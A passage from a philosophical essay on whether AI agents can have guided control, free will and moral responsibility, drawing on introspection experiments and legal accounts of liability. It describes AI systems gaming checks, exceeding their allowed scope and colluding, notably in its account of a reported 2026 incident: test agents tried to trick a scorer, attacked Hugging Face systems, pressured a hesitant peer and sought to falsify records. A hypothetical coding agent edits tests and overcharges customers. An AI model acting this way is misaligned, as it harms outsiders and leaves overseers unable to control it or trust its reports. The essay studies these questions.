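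Spizzirri also moves too quickly from how training shaped a mechanism to what it is now sensitive to. If parents praise a child for telling the truth, the same history of rewards may lead her to care about honesty or only about praise. To find out which, we would watch what she does when nobody is there to praise her, or when a lie would please her parents more. The corresponding tests for the coding agent change the reasons while keeping the mechanism the same. Spizzirri cites research in which models that behaved well in conversation pursued harmful aims once they had tools and some independence. This shows that good conduct in training is weak evidence of responsiveness, but it doesn't rule out responsiveness in a frozen model. Spizzirri himself says that he has no criteria for telling real responsiveness from a sophisticated simulation in a given system.

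Spizzirri's argument is stronger as a point about ownership over time. A system trained to obtain consent may learn that consent means a user's explicit approval. If it later becomes so companionable that users approve of things they would otherwise have refused, its concept of consent misses something important. A system that cannot revise the concept will keep treating those approvals as consent. Spizzirri distinguishes several ways in which a system can be closed to revision. Its parameters, its training objective, or the concepts through which it interprets its values may be fixed, or human oversight may lapse. He regards a system as closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. Retraining such a system every month does not make it open to revision, because each retraining only replaces one fixed target with another.

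This distinction improves on a simple demand for more learning because it concerns what the learning can change. The mercenary came to see his father's aims differently, as well as becoming better at pursuing them.

But an agent can be open to change without controlling it. Beth's values changed completely and quickly in response to other people. An agent that let every conversation reshape its idea of a fair price would satisfy much of what Spizzirri asks for, but a persistent employee could talk it out of the agreed prices in an afternoon. Spizzirri recognises this danger and lists resistance to manipulation among the signs of a sound open system. That resistance has to come from values the agent already holds, and the agent must hold some of them steady while it examines the others.

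## Objections from meaning, self-awareness and life

Suppose the coding agent does well on every test so far. Its goals control what it does, it acts on moral reasons, it resists shortcuts, and it revises some of its values through its own work. A critic could still deny that the agent guides itself. Its words might mean nothing to it, it might not recognise its actions as its own, or it might have nothing at stake because it is not alive.

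### The argument from meaning

Keshet starts from the idea of a commitment. When someone deliberately deceives a friend, we can ask her to justify the lie or take it back, because in lying she committed herself to a course of action. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and answer for them.
2. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
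3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no states that mean anything to them, and they cannot take their actions as their own.
5. Language models therefore lack free will and are not morally responsible.

The argument depends on a distinction between two sources of meaning. Philosophers call the "aboutness" of thoughts and words intentionality. If a woman sees a dog in a yard, her thought is about the dog and has that meaning for her whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that displays "22°C" has only derived intentionality, because the number is about the temperature only for the people who read it. The woman is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

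Keshet understands free will as authorship and rational control, and does not require freedom from determinism. He says his account is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's. He could therefore accept most of the conditions of guided control, but he denies that a language model meets them.

Keshet supports his claim that a model's words mean nothing to it with two older arguments. John Searle argued that a system can manipulate symbols according to rules without understanding them. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could acquire a meaning of their own if they are defined only by other symbols, like words in a dictionary written entirely in a language one doesn't speak. Many current models also process images, but Keshet thinks this helps little, because they rely heavily on text and often describe things that aren't in the picture.

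### What could give a machine's states meaning

Under Dennett's intentional stance, the coding agent has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to it. Keshet answers that a useful prediction does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the agent.

Functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, is harder to dismiss. It implies that anything with the right organisation has beliefs, whatever its material. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about how internal states affect one another, and they can agree that a giant table of ready-made answers has no beliefs. To answer them, Keshet would have to say that even the right internal organisation is not enough, and explain what is missing. He takes no position on what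 intrinsic intentionality consists in, and he allows that physical processes may realise it. If a brain's organisation can realise it, we need a reason why a computer's could not.

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) also adopt the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of what representation is. Roughly, an internal state represents something in the world if it corresponds to that thing, the system uses the correspondence to carry out a task, and some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised this way of carrying it out.

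Suppose training gave the coding agent an internal state that occurs when a file is locked, and strengthened the state's influence because using it avoided wasted steps. If the state now occurs when the file is unlocked, the agent misrepresents the file and its plan goes wrong. The agent differs from the thermometer because this is an error even if nobody reads the state.

Keshet could object that this is an error only by the standards of training, and that nothing has gone wrong from the agent's own point of view. That may be true, but it changes the objection. Having a point of view might require conscious experience, or it might require needs of one's own, and each of these claims needs a separate argument.

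### From predicting words to ignoring reasons

Keshet also argues that training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of human text, and that this objective captures statistical regularities but not meaning or truth. He infers that correlations govern the model's behaviour and that the model does not respond to reasons.

Like Spizzirri, he moves too quickly from what training rewards to what the trained mechanism does. Some texts state an agreed price of $9 and a charge of $14, and then give the refund. Across many such texts with different numbers, a model will predict the refund best if it subtracts. It would then be exploiting a statistical regularity by doing arithmetic. Human writing is similarly full of people who change their plans when they learn that someone will get hurt. A mechanism that tracks which facts count against a plan would help to predict what they do next. Training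 might instead produce reliance on shallow cues, and the models whose moral advice changed with the wording of a question evidently relied on some. The training objective fits both possibilities, so we have to examine a model to find out what it learned.

His description of training also leaves out its later stages. He writes that a model trains on correct human text, not on its own output, and that sampling plays no part until afterwards. This is true of pretraining, but *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes later methods in which a model learns from text it has written. In one, people label steps of reasoning as correct or incorrect, and a second model learns to make the same judgments and then rewards the first for good steps. In another, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, training compares several chains of reasoning and rewards the better ones. These methods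 do not guarantee that the model responds to reasons, but they mean that "trained to predict words" is an incomplete premise for a conclusion about current agents.

Keshet's position is stronger for some of the programs that select among a model's answers. A program that runs a model ten times and takes the most frequent answer doesn't weigh any reasons.

He also gives an example about commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. This is a claim about behaviour, so the delivery company could test it by showing the coding agent both passages, asking it to resolve the contradiction, and checking whether its later decisions follow its answer. An agent that saved its answer and applied it even when doing so made a task harder would have something that works like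 a commitment. By Keshet's standard, however, it would also have to regard the answer as its own.

### Representing an action as one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller divide the requirements of responsibility into control and awareness, and argue that the main difficulty for artificial systems is awareness. They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, and find nothing in it that an artificial system could not have in principle. If someone is drowning, for example, the system has to detect that she needs help and be able to rescue her or call somebody. It could detect the need as people do, from shouts and waving arms, since people have no special sense for needs either.

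A responsible agent must be aware, or able to become aware, of what it is doing, whether that is right or wrong, what will follow from it, and what it could do instead. Software already predicts consequences and compares alternatives, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no obstacle to its representing an action as wrong. The difficulty is awareness of the action, which has to include awareness of oneself as the one performing it. They cite Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who is asked why she is ringing a bell and replies that she didn't know she was ringing it, which shows that she did not ring it intentionally.

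Their own example comes from the Covid pandemic. Marta believes that infected people should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, but a trick of the light hides the change from her, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". Suppose Marta believes him but does not realise she is the Marta he means. She now knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but it would be unfair to blame her, because she lacks the thought she would express by saying "I am going to the cinema with Covid".

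A first-person (or *de se*) representation represents oneself as oneself, so one cannot wonder whether the person represented is oneself. A name is not enough for this, as Marta's case shows, and neither is knowing every impersonal fact. In a case adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, the robots C-3PO and R2-D2 both know all such facts about their surroundings, including that R2-D2 is beeping and C-3PO is talking. C-3PO still cannot work out from these facts which robot it is.

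The coding agent could be in Marta's position. Suppose a log records that "agent 7" raised a customer's price an hour ago. The agent might read this entry, judge the change wrong and carry on with its work. Telling it that it is agent 7 only adds another sentence with a name in it. Better evidence that it recognizes the action as its own would be a change in how it uses the information. It might undo the edit, look for similar mistakes in its other recent work and make its next edit more carefully. If an identical entry named agent 8, it would only report it. The entry about agent 7 would then have much the same practical role that "I did that" has for a person.

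Philosophers disagree about whether such a role is enough, and much of the disagreement concerns consciousness. Ned Block calls a state access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that responsibility requires only something close to access consciousness. They follow Neil Levy, who requires information that the agent can retrieve without effort and that already guides her behaviour. An absent-minded driver who gets home safely had such information about the traffic. If awareness required more than this, we could not blame distracted drivers for the accidents they cause. List also denies that free will requires consciousness.

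First-person representation may require phenomenal consciousness. Some philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and François Recanati, explain first-person content in terms of conscious experience. If they are right, nobody can tell whether a machine is responsible without first knowing what consciousness requires. Sebastián instead explains basic first-person states by their role in an organism's efforts to maintain itself. Others, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation, in which case machines can't be excluded for lacking it.

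Marta's case gives some support to explanations of first-person thought that don't appeal to experience. She is conscious the whole time and still lacks the first-person thought, so experience alone doesn't supply it. She lacks a belief that would lead her to go home. This doesn't prove that a being without experience could have such a belief, but it suggests that what makes the belief first-personal is mostly its role in guiding action.

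### Experiments on introspection

If the relevant awareness is a matter of access, experiments can provide evidence about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. Conversation alone cannot show this, because models have learned from many human descriptions of inner life. Lindsey therefore altered the states and checked whether the reports changed with them.

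To do this, he recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He used the difference as a pattern for the concept of bread, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

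Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals had many false alarms, and models with only pretraining did no better than chance. The results also depended on the question asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

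Another of his experiments is closer to Marta's problem. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, wrote a random word into its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the matching concept into its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. Some models thus seem to check an output against the states that preceded it, which counts against Keshet's claim that no output involves self-reference or ownership. However, Lindsey suggests that the result could be explained by a circuit for checking consistency, which need not represent the model as itself. The model was also easy to fool, since it endorsed something that others had put there, as Beth did.

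In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the injection test on models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also detected injections with very few false alarms, while Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported one. The researchers then added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama and Qwen-3 called this an injected thought too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen-3 tended to answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may notice only that something is unusual. They add that even a model that passed this harder test might not be monitoring itself, since a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large would often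 be right.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) disputes part of this. It counts detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on an internal change, does not rely on reading the model's earlier output, and does not just translate the change directly into an answer. An injection may also push a model towards saying "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such tendency in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions, but other researchers have found it elsewhere. The study therefore makes the model choose between ten positions and "none", so a general pull towards "yes" can't produce the right answer.

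A model's answers can also understate what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports internal signals of injections that the models denied. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning to raise detection to as much as 95.5% for concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms, and that the model named 71.2% of them correctly.

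*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares such results using d′, which converts the rates of correct detections and false alarms to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. Guessing therefore scores 0. Opus 4.1's 20% would give a d′ of about 1.5 if its true false-alarm rate were 1%. A model trained to notice injections scored 5.15, which is equivalent, for example, to detecting 99.5% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) points out that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the injection.

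For guided control, it matters more whether an agent knows what it values than whether it notices a stray concept. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to testing this knowledge. In it, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose flats, refrigerators and holidays on behalf of 100 invented people. Each person gave random weights to five features, and the training text never stated the weights. When the model was later asked how heavily it had weighed each feature, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed. The correlation was 0.10 for ordinary GPT-4o, which could only guess. Training in accurate reporting raised the fine-tuned model's correlation to 0.74. The model may still have been recalling a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing its decisions as it made them.

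Self-control may require less than Singh and colleagues demand. Tom resisted the Burgundy partly because he noticed a conflict building up, and he did not need an accurate theory of where it came from. A signal that something was unusual would help the coding agent against both an insistent employee and an injected concept if it made the agent compare its next command with its earlier judgment. The agent would also have to act on the signal. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Rivera and Africa found that a model can detect such interference without resisting it.

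None of these results shows that a model feels anything. Lindsey could verify that a concept had been injected, and which one, but he could not verify a model's remark that the thought felt intense. He says the results could arguably be evidence of a form of access consciousness but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness.

### Whether an agent must be alive

If first-person representation depends on self-maintenance, as Sebastián proposes, a machine may need some of the organisation of a living thing. Barandiaran and Almendros make self-maintenance a condition of agency itself. They require three things of an agent:

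1. Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so separates itself from its environment.
2. Normativity: because it would otherwise fall apart, some outcomes are good for it and others bad.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with the environment, and regulates them by its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and chemical machinery, sugar is good for it because it would die without food, and it changes direction to find more sugar.

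Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models do not qualify, because people and hardware keep a model in existence, its training objective comes from outside, and nothing it writes puts it in danger. A model also waits for a prompt, though they concede that adding memory, tools and a loop partly overcomes this passivity. They go too far in claiming that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. In one of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 denied detecting an injected thought, wrote the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and corrected its answer.

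In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) defends human free will against the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, also starting from biology. He describes free will as a set of capacities that evolved to let organisms guide their own behaviour. He sees an organism as an integrated self that continues through time, not a machine with separable parts. He argues that no algorithm could fix in advance how much each consideration should count, because that depends on everything else in the situation. The organism has to work out what matters, given its present state and projects, just as a country needs judges because its laws and precedents do not determine every sentence.

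A language model's parameters are fixed, but the weight it gives each consideration depends on the text it is processing. The same model may give speed little weight in an ordinary repair and a great deal when customers cannot place orders. So a model with fixed parameters need not be the algorithm that Mitchell thinks is impossible. His claim that things matter to an organism because of its own needs and projects is a harder objection to free will in machines.

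A natural reply is that biology explains how agency evolved, not what it is. Hearts evolved because they kept animals alive, but an artificial heart also pumps blood. Agency may likewise have begun with cells that had to feed themselves but consist in something else, such as control by goals and responsiveness to reasons. This is a fair answer to an argument from evolutionary history, but it doesn't fully answer Barandiaran and Almendros, who claim that without self-maintenance no outcome would be a failure for the system itself. Someone who rejects their claim needs another source of norms. One candidate is learning from feedback, which on Shea's theory can determine what counts as getting a task right. A critic can reply that this only provides standards by which others judge the system.

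Hunger strikes challenge the biological view. A striker restrains one of the strongest human impulses because of her values, so she is a clear example of guided control, yet she is damaging the body whose maintenance was supposed to give her norms. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this, because they hold that habits also form a network that sustains itself. A person's identity as a philosopher, for example, gives her norms about how to write. The striker may be preserving who she is at the expense of her health. But if a network of habits can supply norms, systems without a metabolism could in principle have them too. The coding agent's notes weakly resemble such a network, because they shape its work and it adds to and corrects them as it works. But they don't tend to sustain themselves, since the agent might do nothing if somebody deleted them.

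The bacterium also meets all these conditions without having any considered judgment for an impulse to override, so the conditions measure something other than guided control. Conversely, it seems possible to imagine a being that nothing could harm but that still deliberated about what is good for others. In a survey by Gray and Gray that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller cite, people credited God with full agency but not with experiences. Such judgments cannot settle what agency is, but they suggest that the ordinary idea of a responsible agent does not include having to stay alive.

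A being with nothing to lose may still have no reason to care about anything. The delivery company could give its agent something to lose, such as a budget that pays for its computing time and shrinks with each complaint about a wrong price. The agent would then have a stake in getting prices right, but also a motive to hide overcharges from customers, which its other values would have to keep in check.

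## What guided control would imply for responsibility and treatment

Even if the coding agent guides its own edits, we need extra premises to conclude that it deserves blame for overcharging a customer, or that the company would wrong it by erasing its notes. These conclusions involve four separate claims: that the agent acts, that it has free will, that it is morally responsible, and that people owe it moral consideration.

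### Four claims about a machine

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, supposes that Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did anything wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Adding a newborn baby and a company to these examples shows how some of the four claims can be true of something when others are not.

| | Acts towards goals | Has free will | Can deserve blame | Deserves moral consideration for its own sake |
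|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gust of wind | No | No | No | No |
| Giraffe | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Hardly | No | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

List treats free will as a descriptive concept, which we apply when it helps explain what a system does. Moral responsibility is a normative concept, and on his view it also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition. A giraffe may be able to choose between two trees, but it can't ask whether it ought to leave one for a hungrier giraffe. So even if the coding agent met all three of List's conditions, we could blame it only if it could also make moral judgments.

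In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, guidance control is closer to responsibility because it already requires an agent to recognise some moral reasons. But responsibility takes more than control. The philosopher Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, lists four conditions: the capacities of an agent, a causal contribution to the outcome, control and knowledge. A host who pours poisoned wine may have full control of her pouring and still deserve no blame if she could not have known about the poison.

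Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do something morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for it. The coding agent might be only a deontic agent, in which case its edit would wrong the customers but the agent would not deserve blame.

In a January 2025 thesis, Semler argues that a machine could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, but that existing systems are not agents at all because they lack mental states. List disagrees, since he thinks we have good reasons to ascribe beliefs and desires to many of them. Semler also finds that existing systems respond very little to moral reasons and lack moral understanding. These findings don't cover the agents of late 2026, but the distinctions don't depend on those findings.

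The last claim concerns moral patients, beings that deserve consideration for their own sake. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent. It is harder to say whether anything could be an agent without being a patient, and Semler leaves open how the two are related.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a problem about machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have known about it. The makers and users of a learning machine may meet neither condition, because its behaviour comes partly from experience they did not choose. If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

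Zoë Porter gives the example of a care home where robots help residents stand up, adapting their pressure and speed to each person. One resident expresses his preference in an unusual way while a lawnmower is making noise outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Physical therapists had helped develop the robot, but nobody foresaw this combination of events.

The lifting robot is plainly not a moral agent, so we can't close the gap by holding it responsible. Porter thinks future machines might come to act for the sake of others and could then bear a small share of responsibility. Even then, the injured resident would need someone to pay for his treatment and make the other robots safe, and a machine without money or authority could do neither.

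Porter proposes tracing responsibility to people through delegation. The care home's manager delegated the lifting to the robot, which its designers and the people who approved it had made fit for delegation. She argues that the harm is attributable to all of them because they took part in the decision to delegate, even though they did not control or foresee what happened. They are therefore the right people to assess morally, and they deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk to residents.

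A defender of a responsibility gap could object that Porter drops the conditions of control and knowledge in just the cases where they are hard to meet. But the manager did control whether to use a robot, and he could have known that an adaptive machine might surprise him. Porter's account is most convincing as a claim about responsibility for imposing that risk. It is less clear why he should be responsible for more than an equally careful manager whose robot never hurts anyone.

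Semler objects to delegating moral decisions to existing systems, even when the results are reliable, because delegation replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. The objection seems stronger when the decision concerns a prison sentence than when it concerns a rounding error, and it would no longer apply if the system became a moral agent.

Sven Nyholm closes the gap by treating the human being and the machine as one system. In a passage List quotes, Nyholm describes them as collaborators and says the people "initiate, supervise, and manage" the machine's agency. On this view, the care home's staff and the machine do the lifting together, with the staff in charge. The same description fits the coding agent while an employee sets its tasks and reads its changes. It fits less well if she stops reading them, because she then manages the agent in name only.

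### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory to specify how much supervision is enough. It is mainly about autonomous weapons, which many governments and campaigners want to keep under "meaningful human control", though nobody had defined the phrase precisely. Having a person present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on helps to cause an attack but hardly controls it.

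Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. The two halves of guidance control then become two necessary conditions on the whole arrangement:

1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may fairly react to her because of those effects.

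They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows a thing only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. One of their examples is a program that sorts photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorts them correctly only because most of the wolves stand in snow, and it would classify a husky in snow as a wolf. A coding agent that leaves the tests alone only when a reviewer will check them has a similar defect, since it tracks whether a reviewer will check and not the harm to customers.

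Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. The delivery company would have the same gap if an engineer knew that the agent sometimes edits tests but thought prices were someone else's job, while the head of accounts took responsibility for prices but believed the agent never touched the tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see tracing as a way to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame, because a person who understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility can act in time.

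The tracing condition resembles the requirement that Fischer was willing to drop because of Phil, who stopped seeing himself as a fair target for blame after a philosopher persuaded him. The new wording avoids that problem because Phil is still in a position to understand that others may fairly blame him. Likewise, a weapon would not fall outside human control just because its commander came to share Phil's view of himself.

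Used this way, the theory locates the relevant control in the human arrangement, not in the machine. If nobody has the understanding that tracing requires, the system is outside meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive to reasons it is. Conversely, a commander may carry out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it tracks her bad reasons, and that she is culpable.

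An agent could therefore have guidance control of its own actions while no person had meaningful control over it. Both kinds of control can also exist together, as when a manager supervises an honest clerk. They conflict if the manager orders an overcharge and the coding agent refuses. The agent fails to track the manager's reasons, but it may still track those of the legislators who prohibited overcharging. The definition allows for this because it doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant, which is a moral question that a theory of control can't answer.

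### Companies as artificial agents

People also design companies for a purpose, and many people hold companies responsible. Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, argues that a company acts freely and is morally responsible because it acts from its own sources of action and its own reasons-responsive mechanism, even though it may at first look like a puppet of outside forces. List thinks companies also meet his three conditions for free will.

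A company's choices can differ from those of its members. Suppose a board of three directors will recall a product only if it is both dangerous and impossible to repair. Ana believes both, Ben believes only that it is dangerous, and Carla believes only that it is impossible to repair. If the board votes on each question separately, a majority accepts each claim and the company recalls the product, even though Ben and Carla think it shouldn't. To explain the recall, we have to refer to the board's procedure and the judgments it produced.

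Courtenage argues that being designed excuses a machine from responsibility, but he makes an exception for companies because their members have wills that no founder determined. His view and Hess's would differ about a company that gradually replaced all its directors, managers and staff with language-model agents while keeping the same goals, procedures and responses to reasons. If Hess is right about what makes a company free, this one should remain free. On Courtenage's view, it would stop being responsible when the last person left, even if its conduct did not change.

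That is awkward for Courtenage. However, blaming companies works largely through people. A fine costs the owners money, and a scandal shames the staff into changing how they work. If no people remained in a company, blaming it might still be accurate but would lose much of its usual effect.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an outside inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

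OpenAI was measuring the agents' cyber skills and had reduced its usual safeguards. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and its instructions ruled out other methods. Many tasks were impossible because the data could not be retrieved through that weakness. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

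Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, most had already got the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. It didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left to run experiments that were likely to ruin those agents' own chances of passing. But agents also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. The group had a common aim and some rules, as a company does, but it is a weak candidate for being held responsible as a group because it lasted only days and could not make its members follow the rules.

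Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied on error-prone AI systems to read most of the transcripts. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The agents' written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced their actions.

Even so, the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is good evidence of intentional agency. Their persistence is hard to understand unless they wanted to pass and believed that the answers alone were not enough. OpenAI could test whether this belief was a difference-making cause by telling some agents that the scorer checks only the answers, and seeing whether they submit them and stop.

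The evidence about reasons-responsiveness is mixed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Whether its refusal shows that the others could have refused depends on what counts as the mechanism. If the mechanism is the model's parameters, and the agent that refused ran on the same model as the others, then their shared mechanism reacted to a moral reason at least once, which is all that Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity requires. If the mechanism also includes the messages each agent had read, we can infer little about the others from one refusal.

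Another agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. A fellow agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, since they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. We usually blame people who give in to group pressure, but we assume they can tell a colleague's demand from a legitimate order. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions, which would be a failure of understanding more than of will.

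Watson would ask whether the agents judged the attack worth doing, all things considered. Some may have, because they thought the research would help their peers. If so, Watson would say they acted freely on bad values. Frankfurt would want evidence that the agents cared which of their motives moved them. Neither inquiry looked for such evidence, so on his account the agents may all have been wantons.

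### The developer's liability

The agents did not track the reasons of the people who ran the test. They responded to an imagined check and exceeded limits stated in their instructions. Tracing is harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

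This resembles the case of the programmers and commanders, in that knowledge and authority were separated. That separation doesn't excuse the company. On Zoë Porter's account, the harm is attributable to the people who decided to run such agents with reduced safeguards. Whether they deserve blame depends on how careful they were, and on whether learning what the models could do justified the risk to outsiders. On Hess's view, the company itself could also be at fault, since it might have failed to connect facts that different employees already knew.

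Legal liability is a separate question, because a company may have to pay for harm without deserving moral blame. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat in an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not cover AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons. Anyone seeking damages must prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence and nobody has settled what reasonable care for such a model involves.

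Weil also considers what would happen if the law gave AI agents duties of their own. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would probably be liable for agents that broke the law to get the score it had asked for, but probably not for an agent pursuing an unintended goal it had acquired in training. A developer could thus owe less when its machine acted more on its own goals, though such a machine is more dangerous. Weil prefers a rule like the one for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals do, however careful the keepers were. This rule would compensate victims without requiring anyone to decide whether the machine was free.

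Two lawsuits against OpenAI focus on the company's conduct. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September 2026, arguing that developers cannot escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "the AI did it", according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026). In November, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI says that the nonprofit's case has no merit and that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, the latter according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

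### Blame and punishment

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the parameters of the internal model. This may protect the public, as a prison does, but punishment in the full sense must also be deserved by the wrongdoer. With a system that people can copy, it is hard to say who the wrongdoer is. If it is the model, any agent that ran on the same parameters shares the guilt, even if it refused to take part. If it is the individual agent, most of the wrongdoers were gone once their runs ended.

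Resetting a system causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the delivery company replaces the coding agent with a copy saved the day before the agent edited the tests. The copy has not overcharged anyone, so there is nothing to blame it for. But it still has the tendencies that led to the edit, so the company has a good reason to retrain it.

Punishment can also deter, but only if the agent expects the penalty and wants to avoid it. A threat to end a run would have done little to deter the agents that risked their own tasks to help the others. Other threats may lead agents to hide what they did. The agents believed the scorer would fail them if it saw how they had found their answers, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

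Retraining might reform an agent more reliably than a threat, but it can change the agent's behaviour without giving it any reason to change. When people blame a wrongdoer, they often give her a reason by telling her what she did and whom she hurt, and asking her to take that seriously. The company could try this by showing the coding agent the complaints of overcharged customers and letting it write its own note for later sessions. If the agent then corrected other wrong prices and took more care with new ones, blame would have had some of the effect it has on people.

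For punishment to be deserved, the one who receives it must be responsible, and the punishment must be bad for them. If nothing can go well or badly for a machine, it might be blameworthy and still be impossible to punish. If things can go badly for it but it is not responsible, punishing it would be as unfair as punishing an infant. While both questions remain open, restricting or correcting a dangerous agent is easier to justify than trying to make it suffer.

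### Whether a self-guided agent should be left free

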